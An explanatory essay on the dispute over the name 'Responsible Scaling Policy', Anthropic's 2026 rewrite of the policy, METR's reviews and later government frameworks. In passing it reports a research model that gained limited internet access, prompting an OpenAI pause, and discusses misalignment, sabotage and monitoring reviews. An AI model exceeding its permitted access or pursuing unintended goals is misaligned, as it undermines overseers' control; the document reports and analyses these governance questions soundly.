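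He was right about the default in both cases, since a developer with such a policy keeps scaling until a test gives a warning. But the name describes this feature accurately. Someone who thinks a developer should have to prove a larger model is safe before building it would disagree with the policy whatever it was called.

James Payor, whose post Habryka quoted, liked most of the content but objected to the name. He thought it implied that there was no reason to just stop, that scaling could be done responsibly, and that the basic framework wasn't open to revision. These assumptions seemed to him "deliberately there to make it harder to coordinate an AI stop". A name that takes scaling for granted could make people who propose a stop seem to have missed the point.

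Payor's charge that the name was meant to get in the way of a pause is weak. Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the framework's content, wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with "framing and language", said that if it were up to him the world would pause now. People can choose a name that gets in the way of something they want, so the name's effect is poor evidence of intent. Anthropic and METR also expected to revise their ideas, though Payor may have meant that they would revise the details and keep the framework.

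Nobody produced evidence on whether the name made a stop harder to coordinate. The name didn't prevent criticism, since Payor, Habryka and Campos all published their objections within weeks. METR edited its post on 26 October 2023, after readers complained that it seemed to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable. In the edited version, METR kept the title but stated that it didn't intend the policies to replace regulation.

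Habryka had a different reason to fear that the debate would close. He said that most people working on AI safety already worked for companies building advanced AI, and that if he didn't object now, too many careers would soon depend on getting along with those companies. That dependence would discourage people from criticizing the policies, whatever they were called.

Campos was mainly worried about policymakers. He expected them to hear "responsible scaling" and conclude that companies had the risks under control, when nobody had shown this. He argued that a policy that left a 1 percent chance of catastrophe should be called "catastrophic scaling". He had asked forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers were several times higher than 1 percent, up to 5 percent. This was an informal survey of people he knew,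 so the numbers are weak evidence about the risk.

The word "responsible" implied that the remaining risk was acceptable, but neither METR nor Anthropic stated what probability of catastrophe would be too high, so no one could check that claim against a figure. The omission matters. As Campos pointed out, American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to meet a theoretical rate of one damaged core in 10,000 years. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction is a hundred times higher than that, and extinction is far worse than a damaged reactor.

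This objection to the name holds up best against the 2023 text, and Christiano largely conceded it. He thought very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold but would still leave a lot of it. He found it reasonable to complain that it is not "responsible" for private companies to create a 1 percent risk of extinction, and concluded that the name might be wrong.

It is less clear that the name misled anyone in government. In May 2024 a commenter on *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* wrote that the vast majority of policymakers had never heard of RSPs, though they knew what voluntary commitments were. But the British government had already adopted a version of the phrase, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* noted with approval.

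### Complaints that would survive a new name

Some critics of the name also disliked the policies. One way to separate the two kinds of complaint is to ask which would remain if Anthropic's document had a plain title, such as "Safety Policy".

Changing the name would resolve most of Payor's complaints but not Campos's main ones. Campos wanted companies to start as other dangerous industries do, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and then searching systematically for everything that could go wrong. Anthropic had instead picked a few dangerous abilities and tested for those. The company called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive in the real world on its own, and he asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had judged badly or been unlucky. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security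 left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal the weights.

Habryka complained that Anthropic had put off the most important decisions. It had promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, and he called this promise an IOU. Greenblatt gave a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would write ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka worried about the other 40 percent, in which Anthropic would have won support with a promise it didn't keep.

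Critics also noticed that the only conditions for stopping that Anthropic had spelled out were security measures, which it could satisfy by spending money and effort, and they doubted that such conditions would ever stop the company for long. Defenders agreed that Anthropic knew how to put the measures in place, but replied that a model might reach the threshold first, and then training would have to stop. Both points are correct. The 2023 policy did commit Anthropic to pausing, but the most likely pause was a short one.

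Another disagreement was about the tests. Greenblatt thought researchers could build reasonably good tests to establish that a model wasn't yet dangerous. Habryka worried more about what would happen after a model failed one. The company would then need to show that its safeguards were adequate, and with billions of dollars at stake, it would be tempted to aim for whatever benchmark would let it continue. Greenblatt agreed that those benchmarks would be very tricky.

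Habryka also saw a conflict between using a policy to state what a company expects to do and using it to bind the company. If people treat every statement as binding, the company has a reason to leave out its honest expectations and promise very little. Greenblatt answered that a policy could contain some firm rules and some sections marked as best guesses, as Anthropic's did.

### The case for the policies and for their name

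The best-known alternative in 2023 was a pause. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, argued that RSPs were "pauses done right". He said that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could ask companies to include that condition in their policies. He also argued that an RSP gave companies and governments something definite to adopt, which a call for "a pause" did not, and that companies would find it easier to promise to stop in future than to stop now.

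The text of Anthropic's policy gave Hubinger a good case. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with its safety procedures, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. The document therefore provides for stopping, even though a reader might take its name to rule that out.

Hubinger's argument is less convincing as a reply to people who wanted an immediate halt. A conditional pause starts when a test gives a warning, whereas the letter called for a pause that would start at once and last until someone had shown it was safe to continue. One person replying to Hubinger added that a company that pauses "until" it considers its models safe will feel the same commercial pressure to resume as it felt to scale. Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a stop with no condition for resuming, but didn't think one was realistic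 yet.

Christiano defended the policies mainly because he expected them to help regulation. He argued that not every company would make voluntary commitments, and that the public ought to demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. But published policies would give outsiders something specific to criticise, and would give regulators tested procedures and people who knew how to run them. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the policies to make regulation harder. This answers the charge that supporters were offering RSPs in place of law. Critics made the opposite prediction, that governments would write weak company policies into law and stop there.

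Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, valued the policies as common ground. Some people believe that AI could soon be catastrophic, while others find the idea far-fetched and would oppose any immediate pause. They could still agree that developers should stop if tests revealed certain abilities. Agreeing on those conditions wouldn't commit anyone to treating them as the only good reasons to stop, and people could add others later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

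Campos replied that this was a compromise with only one side, since it left out people who wanted more caution than Karnofsky's proposal offered. Karnofsky accepted the description. He had sought agreement with people who wanted less caution because he thought that was the most likely way to make progress. That is a sensible political judgement if an immediate stop has no chance, but it also helps explain why people who wanted a stop thought the name reflected a decision made without them.

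Christiano also offered the best argument for the word "responsible". He thought it was good for developers to claim openly that they were acting responsibly, because people could then challenge them when they couldn't defend the claim. A company that calls its scaling policy "responsible" invites people to ask whether following the policy is enough, not just whether the company follows it, and critics asked this in 2023. But these challenges only matter if somebody listens to them, and Christiano himself worried that the word could give a false sense of security.

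Greenblatt agreed that the name suggested false things and thought it was probably a mistake. It didn't seem that bad to him, though he allowed that he might be underestimating the importance of names. He cared more about having a written policy that specified when a company would stop and what safeguards it would use. Outsiders could argue that such a policy was inadequate, and employees could point to it when they objected or blew the whistle. Habryka agreed that such a document would be useful, but he would have preferred frank interviews in which Anthropic's leaders explained why they were building something they thought might kill everyone.

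In a later review of the dialogue, Greenblatt was somewhat more cynical. He wished he had said that companies probably wouldn't pause on their own, and that voluntary policies could therefore help mainly by building consensus or encouraging work on safeguards. He had also come to doubt that companies would commit in advance to specific tests that were hard to cheat. None of these points was about the name, which supports his original view that the content mattered more.

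### The names people proposed instead

| Name | Proposed or used by | What it would have changed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause commitments | Habryka | It puts stopping first and passes no verdict on the policy | It leaves out the safeguards |
| AGI scaling policy | Payor | It drops the praise and says what the company is trying to build | It still assumes scaling |
| Voluntary safety commitments | Campos | It shows that nobody enforces the promises, and doesn't assume scaling | It could cover almost any promise about safety |
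| Risk-informed development policy | OpenAI | It replaces praise with a description of how the company decides | It still assumes development |
| Tiered scaling policy | A commenter in 2024 | It describes how the rules tighten as models improve | It still assumes scaling |
| Frontier safety framework | Google DeepMind | It drops both "responsible" and "scaling" | "Safety" is flattering too, and nothing in the name suggests stopping |

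Greenblatt thought that "conditional pause commitments" was a better term than "responsible scaling policies" and that it described what the policies were trying to be. But the term leaves out that the conditions for pausing depend on which safeguards a company has in place, and he joked that adding "including countermeasures" would make the name terrible.

OpenAI gave a technical reason for leaving "scaling" out of its policy's name. It said a model can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms, so a policy about scaling might miss the danger. This is fair if "scaling" has its usual meaning of using more computing power and data. But METR had defined the word to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, and Anthropic had defined it to include better algorithms, so OpenAI's objection applies to the word rather than to either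 policy. OpenAI didn't mention the praise implied by "responsible", although its name left out that word too. It later called its policy the Preparedness Framework.

By May 2024 the argument had moved to what to call the whole family of policies. In the comments on *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, one participant proposed "voluntary safety commitments", because the public and governments should evaluate whether scaling was responsible. Another disliked the hint that scaling was now safe, but wanted a more specific name, since a company could make a voluntary safety commitment by promising to spend heavily on safety research by 2026 without saying which abilities would make it stop. This participant argued that even sceptics needed a name for the existing approach to distinguish it from better ones. The first participant found this convincing.

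### METR changes its wording

A third commenter in that discussion thought "RSP" was already fairly well established and predicted that the term would change only if METR or several leading companies tried to change it. METR did so within months. In August 2024 it published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024), which compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and used "Responsible Scaling Policy" only as the title of Anthropic's document.

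Whatever METR thought of the criticism, it had a practical reason to switch names. Sixteen companies had just signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind called its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic did. Using Anthropic's title for all the policies would have been confusing.

METR applied the new term retroactively in its March 2025 edition, writing that it had introduced the concept of "frontier safety policies" in 2023, although its post that year was titled "Responsible Scaling Policies". Someone who learned the history from the 2025 edition might not realise that METR had once used the disputed word, or that anyone had objected to it.

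METR's December 2025 edition listed twelve companies' policies. Seven had "frontier" in the title, and only Anthropic's had "responsible" or "scaling". Anthropic kept the name when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The other companies had not needed METR's original name to publish similar policies.

The neutral name also covers policies that commit developers to less. In 2023 METR asked whether a developer was prepared to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. In December 2025 METR found that four of the twelve policies, those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, set no conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy also set no conditions for halting deployment and had no capability thresholds, so it probably would not have met METR's 2023 definition of a responsible scaling policy.

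## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite under the same name

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and kept the title. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to describe the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise and gives its purpose as managing catastrophic risks and ensuring that, from the world's perspective, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

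The new policy allows some releases that the old one would have delayed. Suppose Anthropic considers one of its models unacceptably dangerous, and a careless rival is about to release something similar. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to hold its model until it had better safeguards, unless it invoked an exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic may release the model if it thinks the world will be better off, for instance because staying competitive lets it continue its safety research.

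### The main clauses compared

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic holds the model back | Anthropic decides whether the benefits justify the risks |
| If competitors are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, as an exception | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |
| Protection against theft by governments | A requirement for the most dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
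| Plans for better safeguards | Tied to the next safety level, which was largely undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Public reporting | Key material on tests and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Anthropic asks experts for advice | Compulsory for very capable models if the public report omits important evidence |

Anthropic had already loosened the clause on competitors once. In 2023 it allowed itself to relax its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the second version extended the exception to any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary commercial rival could therefore trigger it. Anthropic could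 then lower its own safeguards, provided it admitted how dangerous AI had become and pressed the American government to act. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, although the promise it qualified was in the first sentence of version 2.2's summary.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors lagged behind. They say that since the 2026 change, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

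Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the catastrophic risks under control. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The promise about a clear lead may also seldom apply. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

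Anthropic also reversed its position on marginal risk. In 2023 it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring the risk its own models added. The new policy lets it justify going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar risks. To do so, it must describe those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, report what it did to encourage regulation, and get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, so it could release a model after publishing a report that describes it as dangerous.

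The rewrite sets out recommendations for the industry beside Anthropic's own plans, so readers can see where they differ. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on two of the four dangers, sabotage by AI systems and AI that helps amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. It makes no such prediction about the other two, new kinds of weapons and AI that automates research. For automated research, it thinks every developer should be able to show that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models and report the results.

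Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence that it would do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but it could have missed the goal.

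Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. In it, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it, whereas in 2023 it wrote "we commit to pause".

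The revisions also narrowed access inside the company. Under version 3.0, all employees with ordinary clearance were to see the complete Risk Reports. Now at least 200 employees get the complete reports, and everyone else with ordinary clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. The number who see the full text matters because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

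### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research institute RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

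Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and changed the policy openly instead.

The argument also changed what "responsible" describes. In 2023 the word described a way of scaling, under certain conditions. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic applied it to companies, warning that if one company paused alone, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". Keeping such developers competitive then becomes a reason to proceed without the conditions. The reasoning may be sound, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is. Campos had made the same objection to METR's escape clause in 2023.

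Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thought none of this needed an unbreakable promise, and he wished the original policy hadn't seemed to make one.

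Karnofsky's best example of success was protection against misuse. To keep Claude from helping amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic needed filters that were hard to get around. Researchers had to build them, engineers had to run them cheaply inside the products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had more pressing work. Karnofsky believed Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, though he wasn't sure it had been worth the effort.

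Karnofsky was less happy with the policy's effect on security. It made people concentrate on theft of the weights, perhaps at the expense of dull, general improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. The higher levels caused a worse problem, because he saw no way to protect the weights from government hackers in the time available without pausing, possibly for years. Everyone therefore knew that declaring a model over the threshold would badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds.

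On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

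Habryka had warned of this kind of pressure in 2023. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty so that employees could describe the risk honestly. Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

### "Commitment" becomes the disputed word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before the time came to break its promise, but he still considered the promise broken. He argued that people had relied on it and would now find it harder to trust Anthropic or any agreement between AI companies and governments.

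Critics could point to earlier statements about the policy. A sceptic had once complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

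Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, because Hubinger was explaining what the policy required, not how firm it was. But he conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, including him, had presented the promises as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and he called this poor judgement. His concession is stronger evidence than Habryka's memory, because Thomas had reason to deny the charge. Thomas and Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent.

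Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, accused Anthropic of using the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the promises had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show governments that such rules worked.

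Few of these critics thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to drop it, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for having made the promise. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

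By then hardly anyone was arguing about "responsible". When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka asked him not to start using that word again so soon. Mowshowitz suggested "intending" instead. Their objection resembled the 2023 complaint about the policy's name, because "committed" implies that something would stop the company from changing its mind.

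Christiano had predicted in 2023 that developers who claimed to be responsible would make themselves easier to challenge. Critics did hold Anthropic to its own standard in 2026, but they quoted the sentence about pausing, not the title. That sentence would have been just as useful to them in a document called "Safety Policy". For more than two years, employees had also been able to defend the company with it whenever someone said that Anthropic would never stop. The criticism and the defence both relied mainly on the promise, and the name seems to have added little.

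Later events supported Habryka's complaint that the promise to define ASL-4 was an IOU. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 2.2, published the same month, included thresholds for more dangerous models but still left the description of the ASL-4 safeguards for a later update. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels were largely undefined and stopped trying to specify them in advance.

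### Was it a good trade?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the third option. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place.

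Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas releasing the model with a report that acknowledged the danger and justified the release would attract much less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, and Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work. They suggested some promises Anthropic could easily have made regardless of competitors, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability.

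They were calmer than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. That expectation is a reasonable basis for judging how the change affects future risk, but it is no comfort to someone who took a job at Anthropic, or held back criticism, because she believed the promise.

Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about losing a fixed point at which development stops. Without one, he said, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

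### Crossing a threshold in November

METR soon examined the claim in the new reporting that, as of July, there was little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think the company monitored its models less well than the published evidence suggested.

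Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, and did neither. The veto may still have influenced the review, since reviewers who hope to be invited again know it exists. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic has promised not to restrict what reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. Even under the weaker terms of this review, the public learned something that Anthropic's own report had not made clear.

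The next dispute was about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal pace and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

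On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

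Five days later Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on current models.

Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to have security that could stop government-backed thieves, and to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with bad goals to an acceptable level. According to Karnofsky, the company couldn't have provided that security in time, so it would have had to stop or use the escape clause. Version 3.4 mostly requires reporting instead. Anthropic has to pursue its roadmap, publish its Risk Reports and, if the public version omits important evidence, submit to a full outside review. The two thresholds aren't defined identically,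 though, and Anthropic might not have declared the old one crossed on expectations alone.

The announcement also gives some support to Karnofsky's earlier argument that Anthropic would find it easier to admit crossing a line once the admission no longer threatened its business. Anthropic did admit it, but candour wasn't its only reason, because METR had just said publicly that the company might already have crossed the line.

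### Stopping with and without the word

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported the resignation and added that Hubinger, now head of alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk.

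Coxon used "responsibly" to mean "carefully", so Anthropic couldn't answer by showing that it had complied with its policy. The policy's title may have made the charge more embarrassing. But Coxon said the same of OpenAI, which calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, so critics can evidently use the word against a company that hasn't adopted it. In November the Future of Life Institute attacked Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

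OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

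Anthropic also slowed down, though no incident had prompted it. Amodei had called for slower progress in September. On 30 November he disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

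Amodei presented these measures as voluntary. Supporters of the rewrite can fairly say that Anthropic slowed down when it was free not to. Critics can reply that nobody outside the company could have required the delay, or could object if Anthropic ended it early. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in the current race, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still judged the company's standards "woefully inadequate".

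The policy's list of dangers also didn't predict when Anthropic would hold back. In February the company removed cyber operations, which it had been keeping under assessment, from the document. In April it withheld Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding software flaws. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for eleven days under a policy with neither "responsible" nor "scaling" in its name. Two companies and a handful of pauses are too few to show what effect a title has, but the titles would have been little help in predicting which company would stop, or over what.

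## How governments took up the practice and what became of the word

Critics feared in 2023 that the name "responsible scaling" would reassure policymakers too easily, and that governments would require no more than companies had volunteered. Five official texts published since then allow a rough test of whether the name limited what officials were willing to ask for. If it did, the texts that use it should require less of developers than those that don't.

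### Britain borrows the phrase

Before hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The first was "responsible capability scaling". The companies published their answers on 27 October, and the government published a guide for readers the same day. The guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), called responsible capability scaling "an emerging framework" for managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, added that several companies were already using the framework. Anthropic, whose own policy was then five weeks old, said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one.

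The guide suggested that developers set risk thresholds, decide in advance which safeguards each threshold requires, and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It also suggested that they tell the government when a model crosses a threshold, and again before releasing it.

In places the British guide went beyond the Anthropic policy whose name it borrowed. It described thresholds as limits on acceptable risk, which Campos had wanted from Anthropic, and asked developers to make them specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. In a separate chapter on reporting, it suggested that developers explain to the government before training a model why the training wouldn't pose an unacceptable risk. This would put the burden on the company before training starts, instead of letting the company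 continue until a test gives a warning.

But none of it was compulsory. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them. The guide also used "responsible capability scaling policy" as the ordinary name for a document that a company's board might approve, and did not mention that critics were disputing the name that same month.

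### Seoul keeps an adverb

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to develop and deploy their models "responsibly, in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". Here "responsibly" nearly means keeping those commitments. The document each company had to publish was now called a "safety framework", and the word "scaling" was no longer used.

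The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, consulting its home government "as appropriate", and the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly.

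Some signatories have done little to carry out the promise, including all four companies whose policies, by METR's count, set no conditions for halting development. Anthropic also signed. When it dropped its own promise in 2026, it published its reasons, which is arguably all the Seoul text requires of a company that changes course.

### Europe adds a regulator

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission says only a few companies fall into this group. A code of practice explains how they can meet those duties. Signing it is optional, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

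*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls the document each signatory must write a "Safety and Security Framework". It looks much like the companies' existing policies. The company sorts risks into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier needs, and sets criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the code's fourth commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the company must then decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model.

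The code also requires information that a company might prefer to leave out. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have built. They must explain whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. They must review the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and record how and why they changed it. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gets an unredacted copy within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's minimum standard might also shape expectations outside Europe.

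The code does mention responsibility, but as something a company assigns to people. A comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes a measure requiring signatories to define, assign and document "systemic-risk responsibilities" at every level of the organisation. Responsibility here means accountability, in that an investigator could look up after an accident whose job it was to prevent it.

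The code leaves the decision to stop with the company, but *Article 93* of the Act behind it allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Another article allows fines for ignoring such a request. The Commission may also make safety measures that a company offers during talks binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 93 covers access to the European market and doesn't mention halting training, so a company could withdraw a model from sale in Europe and keep building its successor elsewhere.

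### California requires a framework

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. He signed a less strict successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe how they do this, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect model weights. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the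 state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The law does not let the state order a developer to stop building or releasing a model. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Due care is close to what most people mean by acting responsibly, but it is called for only in the law's preamble.

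### New York keeps the title and drops the ban

Only one of these laws, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), has "responsible" in its name. It required large developers to have a "safety and security protocol" and appropriate safeguards, and banned them from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

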